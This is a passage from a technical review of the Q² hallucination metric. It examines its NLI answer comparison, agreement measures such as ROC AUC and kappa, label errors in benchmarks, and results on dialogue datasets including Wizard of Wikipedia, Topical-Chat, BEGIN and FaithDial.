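Both versions can miss a "not" that appears only in the response. Suppose the source says that a restaurant serves meat and the response says that it does not. The question could be "What does the restaurant not serve?", with the candidate answer "meat". If the question-answering model overlooks the negation and also returns "meat" from the source, the answers are identical and the question scores 1 without any comparison by NLI.

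**Numbers, dates and names.** In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) changed a single word or short phrase in SNLI captions, usually to create a contradiction. They tested three models that were trained on SNLI and used no outside dictionary.

| Type of change | Example | Accuracy of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | red – blue | 85–96% |
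| Cardinal numbers | five – seven | 53–76% |
| Nationalities | Greek – Italian | 36–71% |
| Countries | Mexico – Peru | 15–66% |
| Ordinal numbers | fifth – 16th | 2–21% |

Accuracy depended largely on whether a word pair was familiar from training. One model was right on 40% of the pairs that had never appeared in a training contradiction, and on 98.5% of those that had appeared at least 100 times. These models are older and weaker than RoBERTa, so the figures are not error rates for Q². But Q² often generates questions about facts such as founding dates and nationalities, which photo captions seldom mention.

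Shared wording may also mislead the NLI model. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that NLI models, including BERT, did very poorly on examples where high word overlap does not mean entailment. Their models were trained on a different dataset from Q²'s, but Q² creates a lot of overlap by putting the same question into both inputs. "When was Maison Verel founded? 1969" and "When was Maison Verel founded? 1854" differ in one token. A model that relied on overlap could label this pair entailment, which would give it a score of 1. Token F1 compares only the answers, so it correctly gives 0.

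Approximate figures need a rule that neither version of Q² has. The language-model grading prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) includes instructions to accept 6.69 for 6.7 and to allow for different units. Token F1 gives no credit in either case. An NLI model has no such instructions, so how it classifies "about 2,000" against "1,987" depends on its training.

The last pair in the table shows that either method of comparing answers can fail when a question has two correct answers. If the source calls Maison Verel both a French fashion company and a large employer in Lyon, a response that uses either description is faithful. But the question-answering model returns only one of them. If the response uses the other, the pair scores 0 under token F1, and also under Q² (NLI) when the label is neutral or contradiction.

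A contradiction label is a risk because both sentences in an SNLI pair describe the same scene, so a model trained on them learns to treat differing details as contradictions. Bowman and colleagues note that a report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one of a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both concern the same event. Assuming that two answers describe the same thing suits a question with one answer, such as one about a founding date, but not a question with several, such as the earlier one about the French flag. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced a successor to SNLI, warns that instructions suited to concrete images may not work for abstract writing.

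Answers that differ from the expected one are often still supported by the source. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0. A third language model then assessed the answers that did not match a reference. On answerable questions, it judged that 35.5% of Claude's non-matching answers and 41.2% of Gemini's meant the same as a reference, but that 95.3% and 94.0% were full answers supported by the passage. Most of the answers that differed in meaning were partial matches that added or left out a meaningful detail, and only a few were unrelated to the reference. The verdicts all come from one model, but the difference is large enough to suggest that checking whether an answer means the same as a reference is a poor substitute for checking whether the source supports it.

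### Turning the answer back into a statement

The form of the input may be another weakness. About 89% of the hypotheses in SNLI are full sentences, while Q² gives its NLI model a question followed by a fragment. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, trained a model to merge a question and its answer into a statement. For example, it turns "Who plays the bad guy in the Good Place?" and "Ted Danson" into "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place." Across five question-answering datasets, an NLI model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when given these statements than when given the question and answer joined together, as in Q².

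Chen and colleagues also used a different premise. They compared the statement with the source sentence that contained the answer, rewritten to make sense on its own. On SQuAD 2.0, their NLI model accepted 82.5% of the correct answers and rejected 78.5% of the answers that a question-answering model gave to unanswerable questions. This kind of check could accept the employer in Lyon if it used the right source sentence. It could also detect a "not" that appears only in the response, because the statement would contain the negation and the source sentence would not.

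## What it means to agree with human judges

Q² (NLI) and Q² (F1) can score the same response differently, and we need human judgements to decide which score is better. To test a metric, researchers run it on texts that people have labelled faithful or unfaithful and measure how well the scores match the labels. There are four main ways to measure this match, and a metric can look excellent on one and mediocre on another.

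### Four measures

Suppose three chatbots wrote two responses each, and a metric scored all six.

| Chatbot | Response | Human label | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | faithful | 0.9 |
| A | 2 | faithful | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | faithful | 0.4 |
| B | 4 | unfaithful | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | unfaithful | 0.2 |
| C | 6 | unfaithful | 0.0 |

**Example-level correlation** compares scores and labels text by text. With faithful counted as 1 and unfaithful as 0, the Pearson correlation here is 0.70. Wang and colleagues' QAGS results are correlations of this kind, multiplied by 100. When several systems have summarised the same articles, researchers may instead compute a correlation for each article and average the results. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) defines summary-level correlation this way. These averages don't reflect differences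 between easy and hard articles, so they are not comparable with the QAGS figures.

**Accuracy at a threshold** is the share of responses classified correctly when a cut-off is used to label each score faithful or unfaithful. If scores of 0.5 or below count as unfaithful, the metric misclassifies only response 3, and its accuracy is 5/6. If a score of exactly 0.5 counts as faithful, the metric also misclassifies response 4, and its accuracy falls to 4/6.

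**ROC AUC** needs no threshold. It compares every faithful text with every unfaithful one and counts how often the faithful text scores higher. If the *m* faithful texts have scores *s*ᵢ and the *n* unfaithful texts have scores *t*ⱼ, then

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>t_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=t_j]\Big)$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The example has nine such pairs. The metric gets eight right and fails only on response 3 against response 4, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots, for every threshold, the share of unfaithful texts that the metric catches against the share of faithful texts that it flags by mistake.

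**System-level correlation** is the correlation, across systems, between the metric's mean score and the mean human judgement. The three chatbots have mean scores of 0.75, 0.45 and 0.10, and their shares of faithful responses are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the correlation is above 0.99.

### Right about systems, wrong about texts

The metric ranks the three chatbots perfectly, yet it scores chatbot B's unfaithful response above its faithful one. A little algebra shows why this can happen on a large scale. Let *p* be the share of a system's responses that are faithful, and let μ_F and μ_U be the metric's average scores for faithful and unfaithful responses. The system's expected score is

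$$\mu_U+p\,(\mu_F-\mu_U)$$

This rises linearly with *p*. So given enough responses, any metric that scores faithful texts even slightly higher on average than unfaithful ones will rank the systems correctly, however much the scores of individual texts overlap. The argument depends on the two averages being the same for every system. A chatbot whose errors are unusually subtle could get a better score than it deserves.

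Q² also ranks systems better than it classifies individual responses. Honovich and colleagues simulated five dialogue systems by drawing responses from one labelled pool, so that between 5% and 25% of each system's responses were unfaithful. Over 1,000 repetitions, the rank correlation between Q² (NLI) and the true order averaged 0.98. But when they classified 600 individual responses, counting scores of 0.5 or below as unfaithful, accuracy was 77.3%, or about 136 errors. Because all the simulated systems drew on the same pool, the assumption about equal averages held by design, and real systems could be harder to rank.

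The system-level test also barely separates the two versions of Q², since Q² (F1) averaged 0.97. On single responses, Q² (F1) was 73.1% accurate, and the version that uses NLI to compare answers judged about 25 more responses correctly. The researchers chose the threshold arbitrarily and note that tuning it might improve the results.

System-level correlations also depend on how different the systems are. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied 16 summarisation systems whose summaries people had rated. It used Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of systems a metric puts in the same order as the human ratings. For BERTScore, τ was 0.77 over all 120 pairs but only 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the right order fell from about 88% to 71%.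 For ROUGE-1, τ was 0.08 when the systems differed by at most half a point, which was the average improvement that recent papers had reported. The closest fifth contains only 24 pairs, and the ratings were for relevance rather than faithfulness, so the exact figures may not carry over to Q². But for Q² too, a high correlation across very good and very bad systems is weak evidence that the metric can tell which of two similar systems is better.

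Question answering shows a similar gap between averages and single texts. In *CUS-QA* (2025), the language model Llama 3.3 70B judged whether answers were correct, and its system-level correlation with human judgement was above 0.95 in most conditions. For single answers, metrics based on language models had correlations of only about 0.6 to 0.8.

### The case for ROC AUC

*TRUE* recommends reporting ROC AUC instead of correlations because developers use these metrics to make decisions about individual texts, such as whether to block an unfaithful reply or remove a bad example from training data. They need to know how many unfaithful texts the metric will catch and how many faithful ones it will reject, which a correlation between system averages doesn't show. AUC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, so a poorly chosen threshold can't lower a metric's score. For datasets with separate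 development and test sets, the researchers also tuned a threshold on the development set and reported accuracy on the test set.

The argument against system-level correlation is convincing, but AUC has a weakness too. It doesn't depend on how common unfaithful texts are, which helps when comparing datasets but means it doesn't show how many of a metric's flags will be wrong in practice. Suppose a metric catches 80% of unfaithful sentences and wrongly flags 20% of faithful ones. If half of 1,000 sentences are unfaithful, it flags 500, 100 of them wrongly. If only 6% are unfaithful, the rate that Ding and colleagues estimated for GPT-5's summaries, the AUC is the same, but the metric flags 236 sentences, 188 of them wrongly.

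Differences between systems can also raise AUC. In the six-response example, eight of the nine pairs compare responses from different chatbots, and the metric gets all eight right. It gets the remaining pair wrong, where both responses come from chatbot B. On this evidence, a developer working only with chatbot B would find the metric useless, despite its AUC of 0.89.

AUC also requires yes-or-no labels, so *TRUE* had to convert graded ones. Where three experts had rated summaries from 1 to 5, a summary counts as faithful only if all three gave it a 5. Where annotators had judged each sentence, every sentence must be consistent with the source. A long summary with one wrong date therefore gets the same label as a complete invention. This puts Q² at a disadvantage, because it averages over its questions and so gives a fairly high score to a text with one error among many correct details.

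### How well the judges agree with each other

All four measures treat the human labels as correct, but people disagree about faithfulness too. Raw agreement is a misleading way to measure this. Two annotators who each label 90% of texts faithful at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but uses observed and expected disagreement, as 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, and can also handle ratings on a scale.

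For the Q² dialogue data, three of the paper's authors each labelled the same 100 responses and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.853. The crowd workers who judged summaries for QAGS reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum. The gap is too wide to be explained by the difference between the two statistics. The Q² annotators shared an understanding of the task and compared a short reply with a short passage, whereas the QAGS workers compared a summary with a whole news article. The Q² annotators had also picked unfaithful responses that were clear and coherent, and skipped replies that were only small talk. But using authors as annotators meant that people who knew how Q² works produced the labels for testing it.

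Noisy labels limit how well any metric can correlate with them. A rough estimate of this limit for QAGS treats alpha as the reliability ρ of one annotator. Three annotators together have a reliability of 3ρ/(1 + 2ρ), and the square root of that is the highest correlation expected for a perfect metric. This gives about 0.87 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.78 for XSum. QAGS's correlation on XSum was 0.17, so noise in the labels accounts for only a small part of its poor result.

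### When the label is wrong

The *TRUE* researchers checked the labels by hand, using the three metrics that did best in their comparison: a larger version of Q² and two NLI-based metrics.

| Examples checked | Number | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All three metrics disagreed with the label | 80 | 35 (44%) |
| One or two metrics disagreed with the label | 100 | 27 (27%) |
| Chosen at random | 100 | 10 (10%) |

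Some of the metrics' apparent failures were therefore correct. But the 44% overstates how often labels are wrong across the datasets, because the examples were chosen where three good metrics all contradicted the label, and such labels are more likely than usual to be wrong. The random sample is a better guide, and with 100 examples its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%.

Nor does the audit excuse most of the failures. In 45 of the 80 hardest examples the label was right and all three metrics were wrong. The effect on AUC can be estimated too. If a fraction *e* of the labels in a balanced dataset were flipped at random, a metric with a true AUC of *A* would appear to have

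$$A_{\text{observed}}=A(1-2e)+e$$

If 10% of labels were wrong at random, a metric with a true AUC of 0.90 would score 0.82. Such errors would lower the scores of all good metrics but leave their order unchanged.

Real labelling errors are not random, and they can change how metrics rank. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had a group of language models relabel 160 examples from each of four datasets in *TRUE*. Two of the researchers then reread the examples on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. They sided with the models in a little under half of these cases. One disputed reply was "She is the nominee in 2016", which the dataset counted as unfaithful although the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for that year.

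| Type of text | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | 21.2% |
| Summaries | 16.9% |
| Fact-checking | 8.1% |
| Paraphrase | 6.2% |

With the corrected labels, GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a small model the researchers had trained on data from the same datasets, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth out of nine. It may have learned the annotators' mistakes. However, the correction method favours language models. The researchers reread only examples where the language models' answers differed from the label, so corrections could only bring labels closer to those answers, and errors that the models shared with the original annotators remained. The method therefore probably exaggerates the size of the changes, though their direction is credible.

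In the same study, agreement depended strongly on the annotators and the examples. Crowd workers with little screening had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07. The two experts reached only 0.49 on the disputed examples when they worked separately, and 0.85 after discussing their differences. Even careful annotators evidently find some cases hard, so the 0.853 for the Q² data should not be taken as typical of such cases.

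People also overlook errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-annotated part of an existing dataset, with a language model suggesting errors for people to accept or reject. Recorded errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Annotators agreed well on a sample of 150 examples, with a kappa of 0.73, but the researchers had removed 181 examples in which the annotators could not decide whether a suggestion was a real error.

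### Labels bunched at one end

Agreement figures can also drop sharply when nearly every text is faithful. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) evaluated a system that answers questions from the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators rated 100 of its responses from 1 to 5, and a language model rated the same responses.

| Quality rated | Mean human rating | Krippendorff's alpha among annotators | Spearman correlation with the model | Model's mean absolute error |
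|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.78 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Relevance of the answer | 4.18 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Quality of the retrieved articles | 4.21 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The model's ratings of faithfulness were about as close to the human averages as its ratings of the other two qualities, but the correlation was clearly lower for faithfulness. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. When ratings cluster near 5, they vary little, and small differences of opinion make up most of that variation. The close pairs of summarisation systems in the study by Deutsch and colleagues pose a similar problem, because noise can easily hide small true differences.

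Hussain and Nielbo attribute the alpha of 0.01 to the bunched ratings rather than real disagreement, which is only partly right. Suppose two annotators each give 95 of 100 answers a 5 and the other five a 4. Their alpha is 1 if they give the 4s to the same five answers, but slightly below 0 if they give them to entirely different answers, even though they still agree on 90% of the ratings. An alpha near 0 is thus compatible with broad agreement that the system is faithful, but it also means that the annotators did not agree on which answers fell short, which are the answers a hallucination metric is supposed to find. It is also hard to see how the average of three such unrelated sets of ratings could have a correlation of 0.59 with the model's ratings, and the paper does not explain this.

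AUC becomes imprecise when unfaithful texts are rare, though their rarity alone does not lower it. With five unfaithful texts in 100, the estimate depends heavily on how the metric scored those five. Honovich and colleagues avoided this by collecting equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful responses for their main test.

### Agreement on the wrong question

Annotators can agree closely with each other and still give the wrong labels for testing a metric, if they define hallucination differently from the metric. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines three datasets that pair a question with a short reference answer. One annotator labelled 900 answers from three small language models, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.808 overall and ranged from 0.690 to 0.832 across the datasets.

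These annotators judged factual correctness, not faithfulness to the reference. If the reference was "Paris", they accepted "Paris, the capital of France" because the added detail is true, even though the reference does not contain it. They counted "Paris, founded in 1887" as a hallucination because the date is false.

The researchers then asked seven language models to label the same answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer does not support. Another told the model to accept correct additions and flag only contradictions and false details. The table gives the kappa between two of these LLM judges and the human labels, for 300 answers from each of two models.

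| LLM judge | Answers from | Faithfulness prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Llama-3-8B | 0.306 | 0.779 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mistral-7B | 0.021 | 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama-3-8B | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistral-7B | 0.693 | 0.706 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 110 of Llama's answers that the annotator had accepted and missed only one that the annotator had rejected. With the correctness prompt, it flagged 20 and missed 13. The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured, so the researchers used GPT-5-mini to test whether that explained the difference. Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt made no detectable difference, and shortening the correctness prompt did not worsen the results. The improvement therefore came from the change of criterion, though not every judge improved. The small model Llama-3-8B agreed less with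 the annotator on two of the three sets of answers, because it began to miss many real errors.

An NLI model similar to the one in *TRUE* had a kappa of only 0.03 to 0.05 with the human labels at the usual threshold. Nearly all its errors were answers that it flagged but the annotator accepted. A one-word reference rarely entails a full sentence, even a true one, so these errors do not show that the model is bad at NLI. Valjakka and colleagues stress that their error counts apply only to factual correctness. They collected no human labels for faithfulness, so GPT-5.4 may have followed the stricter prompt correctly.

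Q² would have the same mismatch on such data, because it gives no credit for a true detail if its question-answering model finds no answer in the source. Low agreement with correctness labels would then be little evidence of how well Q² detects unfaithful text.

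## Dialogue: the original tests and a later challenge

Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on three dialogue datasets, and it did better than the rival metrics on all of them. A larger benchmark, BEGIN, later included responses with much longer sources. Q² gave nearly the same scores to faithful and unfaithful responses with these longer sources.

### The Wizard of Wikipedia responses

The main test uses Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one speaker, the wizard, tells a curious partner about a topic with the help of a sentence or two from Wikipedia. The researchers ran two chatbots on it: MemNet, from the dataset's makers, and the newer dodecaDialogue. Three of the researchers read randomly drawn responses until they had 150 unfaithful and 150 faithful ones from each chatbot, or 600 in total. They also labelled the other chatbot's response at the same point in each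 conversation, which brought the total to 1,088.

Of the 1,088 responses, 460 (42%) are unfaithful. The accuracy figures below seem to be based on the balanced set of 600 responses, because each is the average of the metric's success rates on faithful and unfaithful responses.

The annotators looked for challenging errors in clear, coherent responses. This makes the test more demanding, because such errors are harder to catch than garbled text. In one response, the chatbot said that French cuisine had influenced Italian cuisine, the reverse of the claim in the source.

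The annotators also skipped faithful responses that were only small talk, such as "Hi, how are you?", which makes the test easier. Only 39 of the 600 selected responses (6.5%) had no usable question and needed the end-to-end NLI fallback, compared with about 20% of randomly drawn responses. Small talk that the fallback labels neutral counts as unfaithful at the threshold the researchers used. A developer who runs Q² on everything a chatbot writes would therefore probably see a higher rate of false alarms than in this test.

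For the same reason, the data are weak evidence of the pronoun filter's value. The researchers switched it off in a simplified version of Q² that generated one question per candidate answer. The gap between the average scores of faithful and unfaithful responses went from 0.435 to 0.432 for dodecaDialogue and from 0.576 to 0.580 for MemNet. A sample with more small talk might have shown a benefit.

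The average scores come out in the right order for both chatbots and both versions of Q².

| Chatbot | Responses | Q² (NLI) | Q² (F1) | Questions with no source answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dodecaDialogue | unfaithful | 0.238 | 0.159 | 55% |
| dodecaDialogue | random sample | 0.496 | 0.349 | 30% |
| dodecaDialogue | faithful | 0.696 | 0.516 | 15% |
| MemNet | unfaithful | 0.135 | 0.123 | 62% |
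| MemNet | random sample | 0.448 | 0.387 | 32% |
| MemNet | faithful | 0.756 | 0.661 | 10% |

Much of the separation comes from questions with no answer in the source (last column), which Q² scores without comparing answers. More than half of the questions about unfaithful responses were of this kind, and they scored 0 in both versions. As a further check, the researchers replaced each source with one from a different conversation. The question-answering model then found no answer to 99.6% of the questions, and the average score was 0. When the replacement source came from another turn of the same conversation, the average was still only 0.02.

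Comparing answers by NLI rather than token F1 helped most with faithful responses from dodecaDialogue, raising their average score by 0.18. These responses share fewer words with their sources than MemNet's faithful responses do, so token F1 undervalues more of their correct answers.

### Sorting single responses

Honovich and colleagues classified a response as unfaithful if it scored 0.5 or below. In the table, recall for a class is the share of its responses that the metric classified correctly, and precision is the share of responses the metric put in that class that belong there.

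| Metric | Unfaithful: precision | Unfaithful: recall | Faithful: precision | Faithful: recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q² (NLI) | 73.0% | 86.7% | 83.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% |
| Q² (F1) | 67.1% | 91.0% | 85.9% | 55.2% | 73.1% |
| End-to-end NLI | 61.2% | 83.7% | 74.1% | 46.8% | 65.3% |

Q² (F1) flagged 273 of the 300 unfaithful responses, 13 more than Q² (NLI). But it also flagged about 134 of the 300 faithful ones, compared with about 96 for Q² (NLI). Both differences arise because token F1 gives reworded answers low scores, so more responses, both faithful and unfaithful, score 0.5 or lower. The responses that entailment labels raise above 0.5 are mostly faithful, but some are unfaithful, for example when one detail is right and another is wrong.

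Part of the gap in accuracy may come from the threshold, since 0.5 is a stricter cut-off for Q² (F1), which gives lower scores. Q² (F1) flagged about 407 responses as unfaithful and Q² (NLI) about 356, when the true number was 300. A lower threshold for Q² (F1) would accept more of the faithful responses and might narrow the gap.

The lead over end-to-end NLI is larger, at 12 points for Q² (NLI). Both versions of Q² had better precision and recall than the other metrics at every threshold. End-to-end NLI has only three possible scores, so at a cut-off of 0.5 it accepts a response only if the label is entailment. The possible mix-up of premise and hypothesis may also have weakened this baseline.

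The 67.9% figure may matter most to a developer, because it means that even the better version rejected almost a third of the faithful responses, in a sample that contained no pure small talk.

### The simulated systems

The near-perfect rank correlations in the system-level test, 0.980 for Q² (NLI) and 0.971 for Q² (F1), are much less informative than they look. Honovich and colleagues used 244 points in conversations that had both a faithful and an unfaithful response. They simulated five systems by drawing from this pool 350 times for each, with repetition, and fixing the share of unfaithful responses.

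With five systems, Spearman's rank correlation simplifies to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{5(5^2-1)}=1-\frac{\sum d_i^2}{20}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between a system's true rank and the rank that the metric gives it. The smallest possible mistake is to swap two neighbours. This makes the sum 2 and the correlation 0.9, so no value between 0.9 and 1 can occur unless systems tie. If every mistake was of this kind, Q² (NLI) made one in about 200 of the 1,000 repetitions and Q² (F1) in about 290. Both versions have the same confidence interval, from 0.9 to 1. More repetitions would not help much, because they all reuse the same 244 pairs of responses.

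The test does show that some metrics are worse. BLEU, another score based on shared runs of words, averaged 0.31, while end-to-end NLI averaged 0.92, simple word overlap 0.88 and BERTScore 0.85.

### Topical-Chat

The second dataset comes from *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), which introduced a metric of general dialogue quality and collected human ratings to test it. The rated responses belong to conversations from Topical-Chat, a corpus in which people discuss facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. One of the ratings, "Uses Knowledge", runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a response uses the fact it was supposed to draw on. Honovich and colleagues excluded eight conversations that had no such fact, which left 52 conversations with five responses each, or 260 in total.

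| Metric | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Q² (NLI) | 0.458 | 0.470 |
| USR | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Q² (F1) | 0.393 | 0.411 |
| METEOR | 0.391 | 0.333 |

METEOR is a word-overlap metric that also accepts synonyms. The figures for USR and METEOR come from Mehri and Eskenazi, so they include the conversations without a fact. The Q² paper reports a statistically significant improvement over these baselines (p < 0.001). That is hard to believe of the Spearman correlation, which is only 0.011 higher than USR's. With 260 responses, the 95% confidence interval for Q² (NLI) is about 0.36 to 0.55. The lead in Pearson correlation is more substantial.

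The "Uses Knowledge" rating also differs from faithfulness. Suppose a system is given the fact that a series has over 750 episodes. The response "I used to watch it too" makes no false claim about the source, but it should get 0 because it doesn't use the fact. A response that mentions the 750 episodes and then invents a director uses the fact but is unfaithful. The researchers chose this rating because a system that uses its knowledge properly should also state it correctly. That is reasonable, but it makes the rating an indirect measure of faithfulness.

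The mixture of responses also makes the result harder to interpret. In each conversation, a single model wrote four of the five responses, using different settings, and a person wrote the fifth. Annotators gave the human responses an average of 0.96 for using knowledge and the model's responses 0.34 to 0.47. They also found only about half of the model's responses understandable. Any metric that scores well-formed human replies above broken machine text would gain some correlation here, whether or not it measures faithfulness.

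### Dialogue NLI

The third test checks whether a speaker's statements fit a persona or earlier remarks. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) built the dataset from conversations in which each speaker plays a character described by a few sentences. Sentence pairs carry the usual three NLI labels, but the researchers interpret contradiction loosely. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" count as a contradiction because the same character is unlikely to say both.

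Honovich and colleagues merged the neutral and contradictory pairs into one inconsistent class and used separate development data to set the threshold at 0.1. Q² (NLI) classified 74.5% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 67.4% for end-to-end NLI. They give no accuracy figure for Q² (F1).

Both results look weaker when compared with a program that always answers "inconsistent". Of the 12,376 pairs in the test set, 4,327 are entailments, so that program would be right 65.0% of the time. End-to-end NLI scores only 2.4 points higher, and Q² scores 9.5 points higher.

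The comparison may also be slightly unfair to end-to-end NLI. It got credit for labelling a neutral pair either neutral or contradictory, but the paper doesn't specify whether it also got credit for labelling a contradiction neutral. If not, it faced a stricter test than Q², which only had to recognise both kinds of pair as inconsistent.

The paper lists two further baselines, with accuracies of 47.0% and 51.5%, but these figures are from Welleck and colleagues' three-label task, so they aren't comparable. On that harder task, a model that Welleck and colleagues trained on their own dataset reached 92.5%. Q² wasn't trained on that dataset, so its result is best read as moderately good transfer to persona checking.

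The test also departs from the idea of faithfulness behind Q². About 18% of the pairs match a persona sentence with an unrelated remark, such as a statement about drinking espresso with "how are you today?" Treating these pairs as inconsistent penalises the kind of small talk that the main test left out.

### The BEGIN benchmark

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) introduced BEGIN in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* to test the metrics themselves. An early version used only Wizard of Wikipedia. The results below come from the 2022 version, which has about 12,000 responses from four dialogue models, each trained on three corpora: Wizard of Wikipedia, Topical-Chat and CMU-DoG, a set of conversations about films.

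Three annotators sorted each response into one of three classes:

- Fully attributable responses (23.5%) convey only information that the source supports.
- Unattributable responses (70.1%) contain at least some information that it does not support.
- Generic responses (6.4%) are too vague to convey anything new, such as "I don't know about that".

A Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7 indicates fairly good agreement among the annotators. One unattributable response said that Ringo Starr created Pokémon. Its source mentions both Starr and Pokémon, but says that Starr narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*.

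The researchers examined eight metrics, including word-overlap scores, BERTScore, Q² and NLI-based classifiers. Q² usually scored attributable responses higher than unattributable ones, but it scored harmless generic responses, such as "I'm not sure", about as low as unattributable ones. The original test couldn't reveal this weakness because its faithful responses all used the source.

To find out what affects the metrics' scores, Dziri and colleagues grouped the responses by density, the average length of the passages that a response copies word for word from the source. Every metric scored responses that copy a lot highest and those that rephrase lowest. On average, unattributable responses that copied a lot scored higher than attributable responses that used their own words. The researchers call this a spurious correlation, since copying often accompanies faithfulness but doesn't guarantee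 it, as the Pokémon response shows.

Q² was the only metric that still clearly separated attributable from unattributable responses among those that rephrase heavily. Its scores are therefore still useful for comparing two rephrased responses. A fixed threshold works less well, because a faithful paraphrase can score below it while a largely copied response with an error scores above it.

The results by corpus are the most damaging.

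| Corpus | Average length of the source | Q² scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 27 words | highest for all three classes |
| CMU-DoG | 215 words | nearly the same for attributable and unattributable responses |
| Topical-Chat | 271 words | nearly the same for attributable and unattributable responses |

Dziri and colleagues found the same pattern for the other metrics and concluded that all of them do worse with longer sources. That is plausible for Q², since a longer text gives the question-answering model more chances to pick the wrong span or miss the right one. But the researchers did not vary source length within a corpus. The three corpora also differ in topic, style and type of source, and three data points are too few to separate these influences.

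Some of the overlap may come from how the classes are defined. Under BEGIN's instructions, annotators count personal stories and opinions as unsupported information, whereas Q² is designed to ignore them. A response that reports a film's plot correctly and adds "I cried at the end" is unattributable in BEGIN, but can get a perfect score from Q². This could explain why some unattributable responses score too high. It can't explain why attributable responses score so much lower on CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat than on Wizard of Wikipedia, because attributable responses contain no such additions.

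On Wizard of Wikipedia, Q² scores faithful responses higher in both BEGIN and the original tests, and the sources are short in both. The results on Topical-Chat appear to conflict, probably because the sources differ. Mehri and Eskenazi paired each response with a single fact that a program had selected as most relevant, while BEGIN supplies a source ten times as long as Wizard of Wikipedia's. The original tests therefore covered only the easier situation, in which something has already picked out the relevant sentence. BEGIN is the better guide to the many deployed chatbots that receive several paragraphs from a search system.

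The BEGIN paper shows the distributions of Q² scores but gives no single measure of agreement, such as the AUC in *TRUE*, so it is difficult to say how much worse Q² gets.

### FaithDial: both versions beside human judgements

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) gives more evidence on how the two versions compare. Annotators edited the wizards' responses in Wizard of Wikipedia to make them faithful, because 71.4% of the original human-written responses contained hallucinations. The researchers then trained chatbots on the original responses, the edited ones or both. They scored the chatbots with Q² and had three people judge 200 responses from each of eight models.

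All the models are variants of T5, and the name after each hyphen refers to a technique for reducing hallucination. Q² scores here are out of 100.

| Model | Training responses | Judged hallucinated | Q² (NLI) | Q² (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | original | 55.8% | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| T5-CTRL | original | 44.2% | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| T5-LossTruncation | original | 42.5% | 79.4 | 71.2 |
| T5-LossTruncation | edited | 24.2% | 80.2 | 71.9 |
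| T5 | edited | 23.2% | 79.5 | 70.4 |
| T5 | both | 20.9% | 80.1 | 70.2 |
| T5-CTRL | edited | 20.8% | 81.5 | 72.4 |
| T5-InfoNCE | edited | 19.9% | 80.9 | 70.8 |

The paper doesn't calculate how well the rankings agree, but this can be calculated from the table, assuming that the model called T5-WoW in the human evaluation is the one trained on both sets. The Spearman correlation between low hallucination and a high score is 0.90 for Q² (NLI) and 0.45 for Q² (F1), though the latter is not distinguishable from zero with only eight models.

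This is better evidence for the NLI comparison than the simulated systems, because these are real chatbots that behave differently from one another. It is still limited, because the last five models are within 4.3 points of each other in the human judgements, and with 200 responses each their true order is uncertain. The clear difference is between the three models trained on the original responses and the other five. Q² (NLI) ranks those three lowest, but the best of them scores only 0.1 below the next model. Q² (F1) ranks that same model above three of the five better ones.

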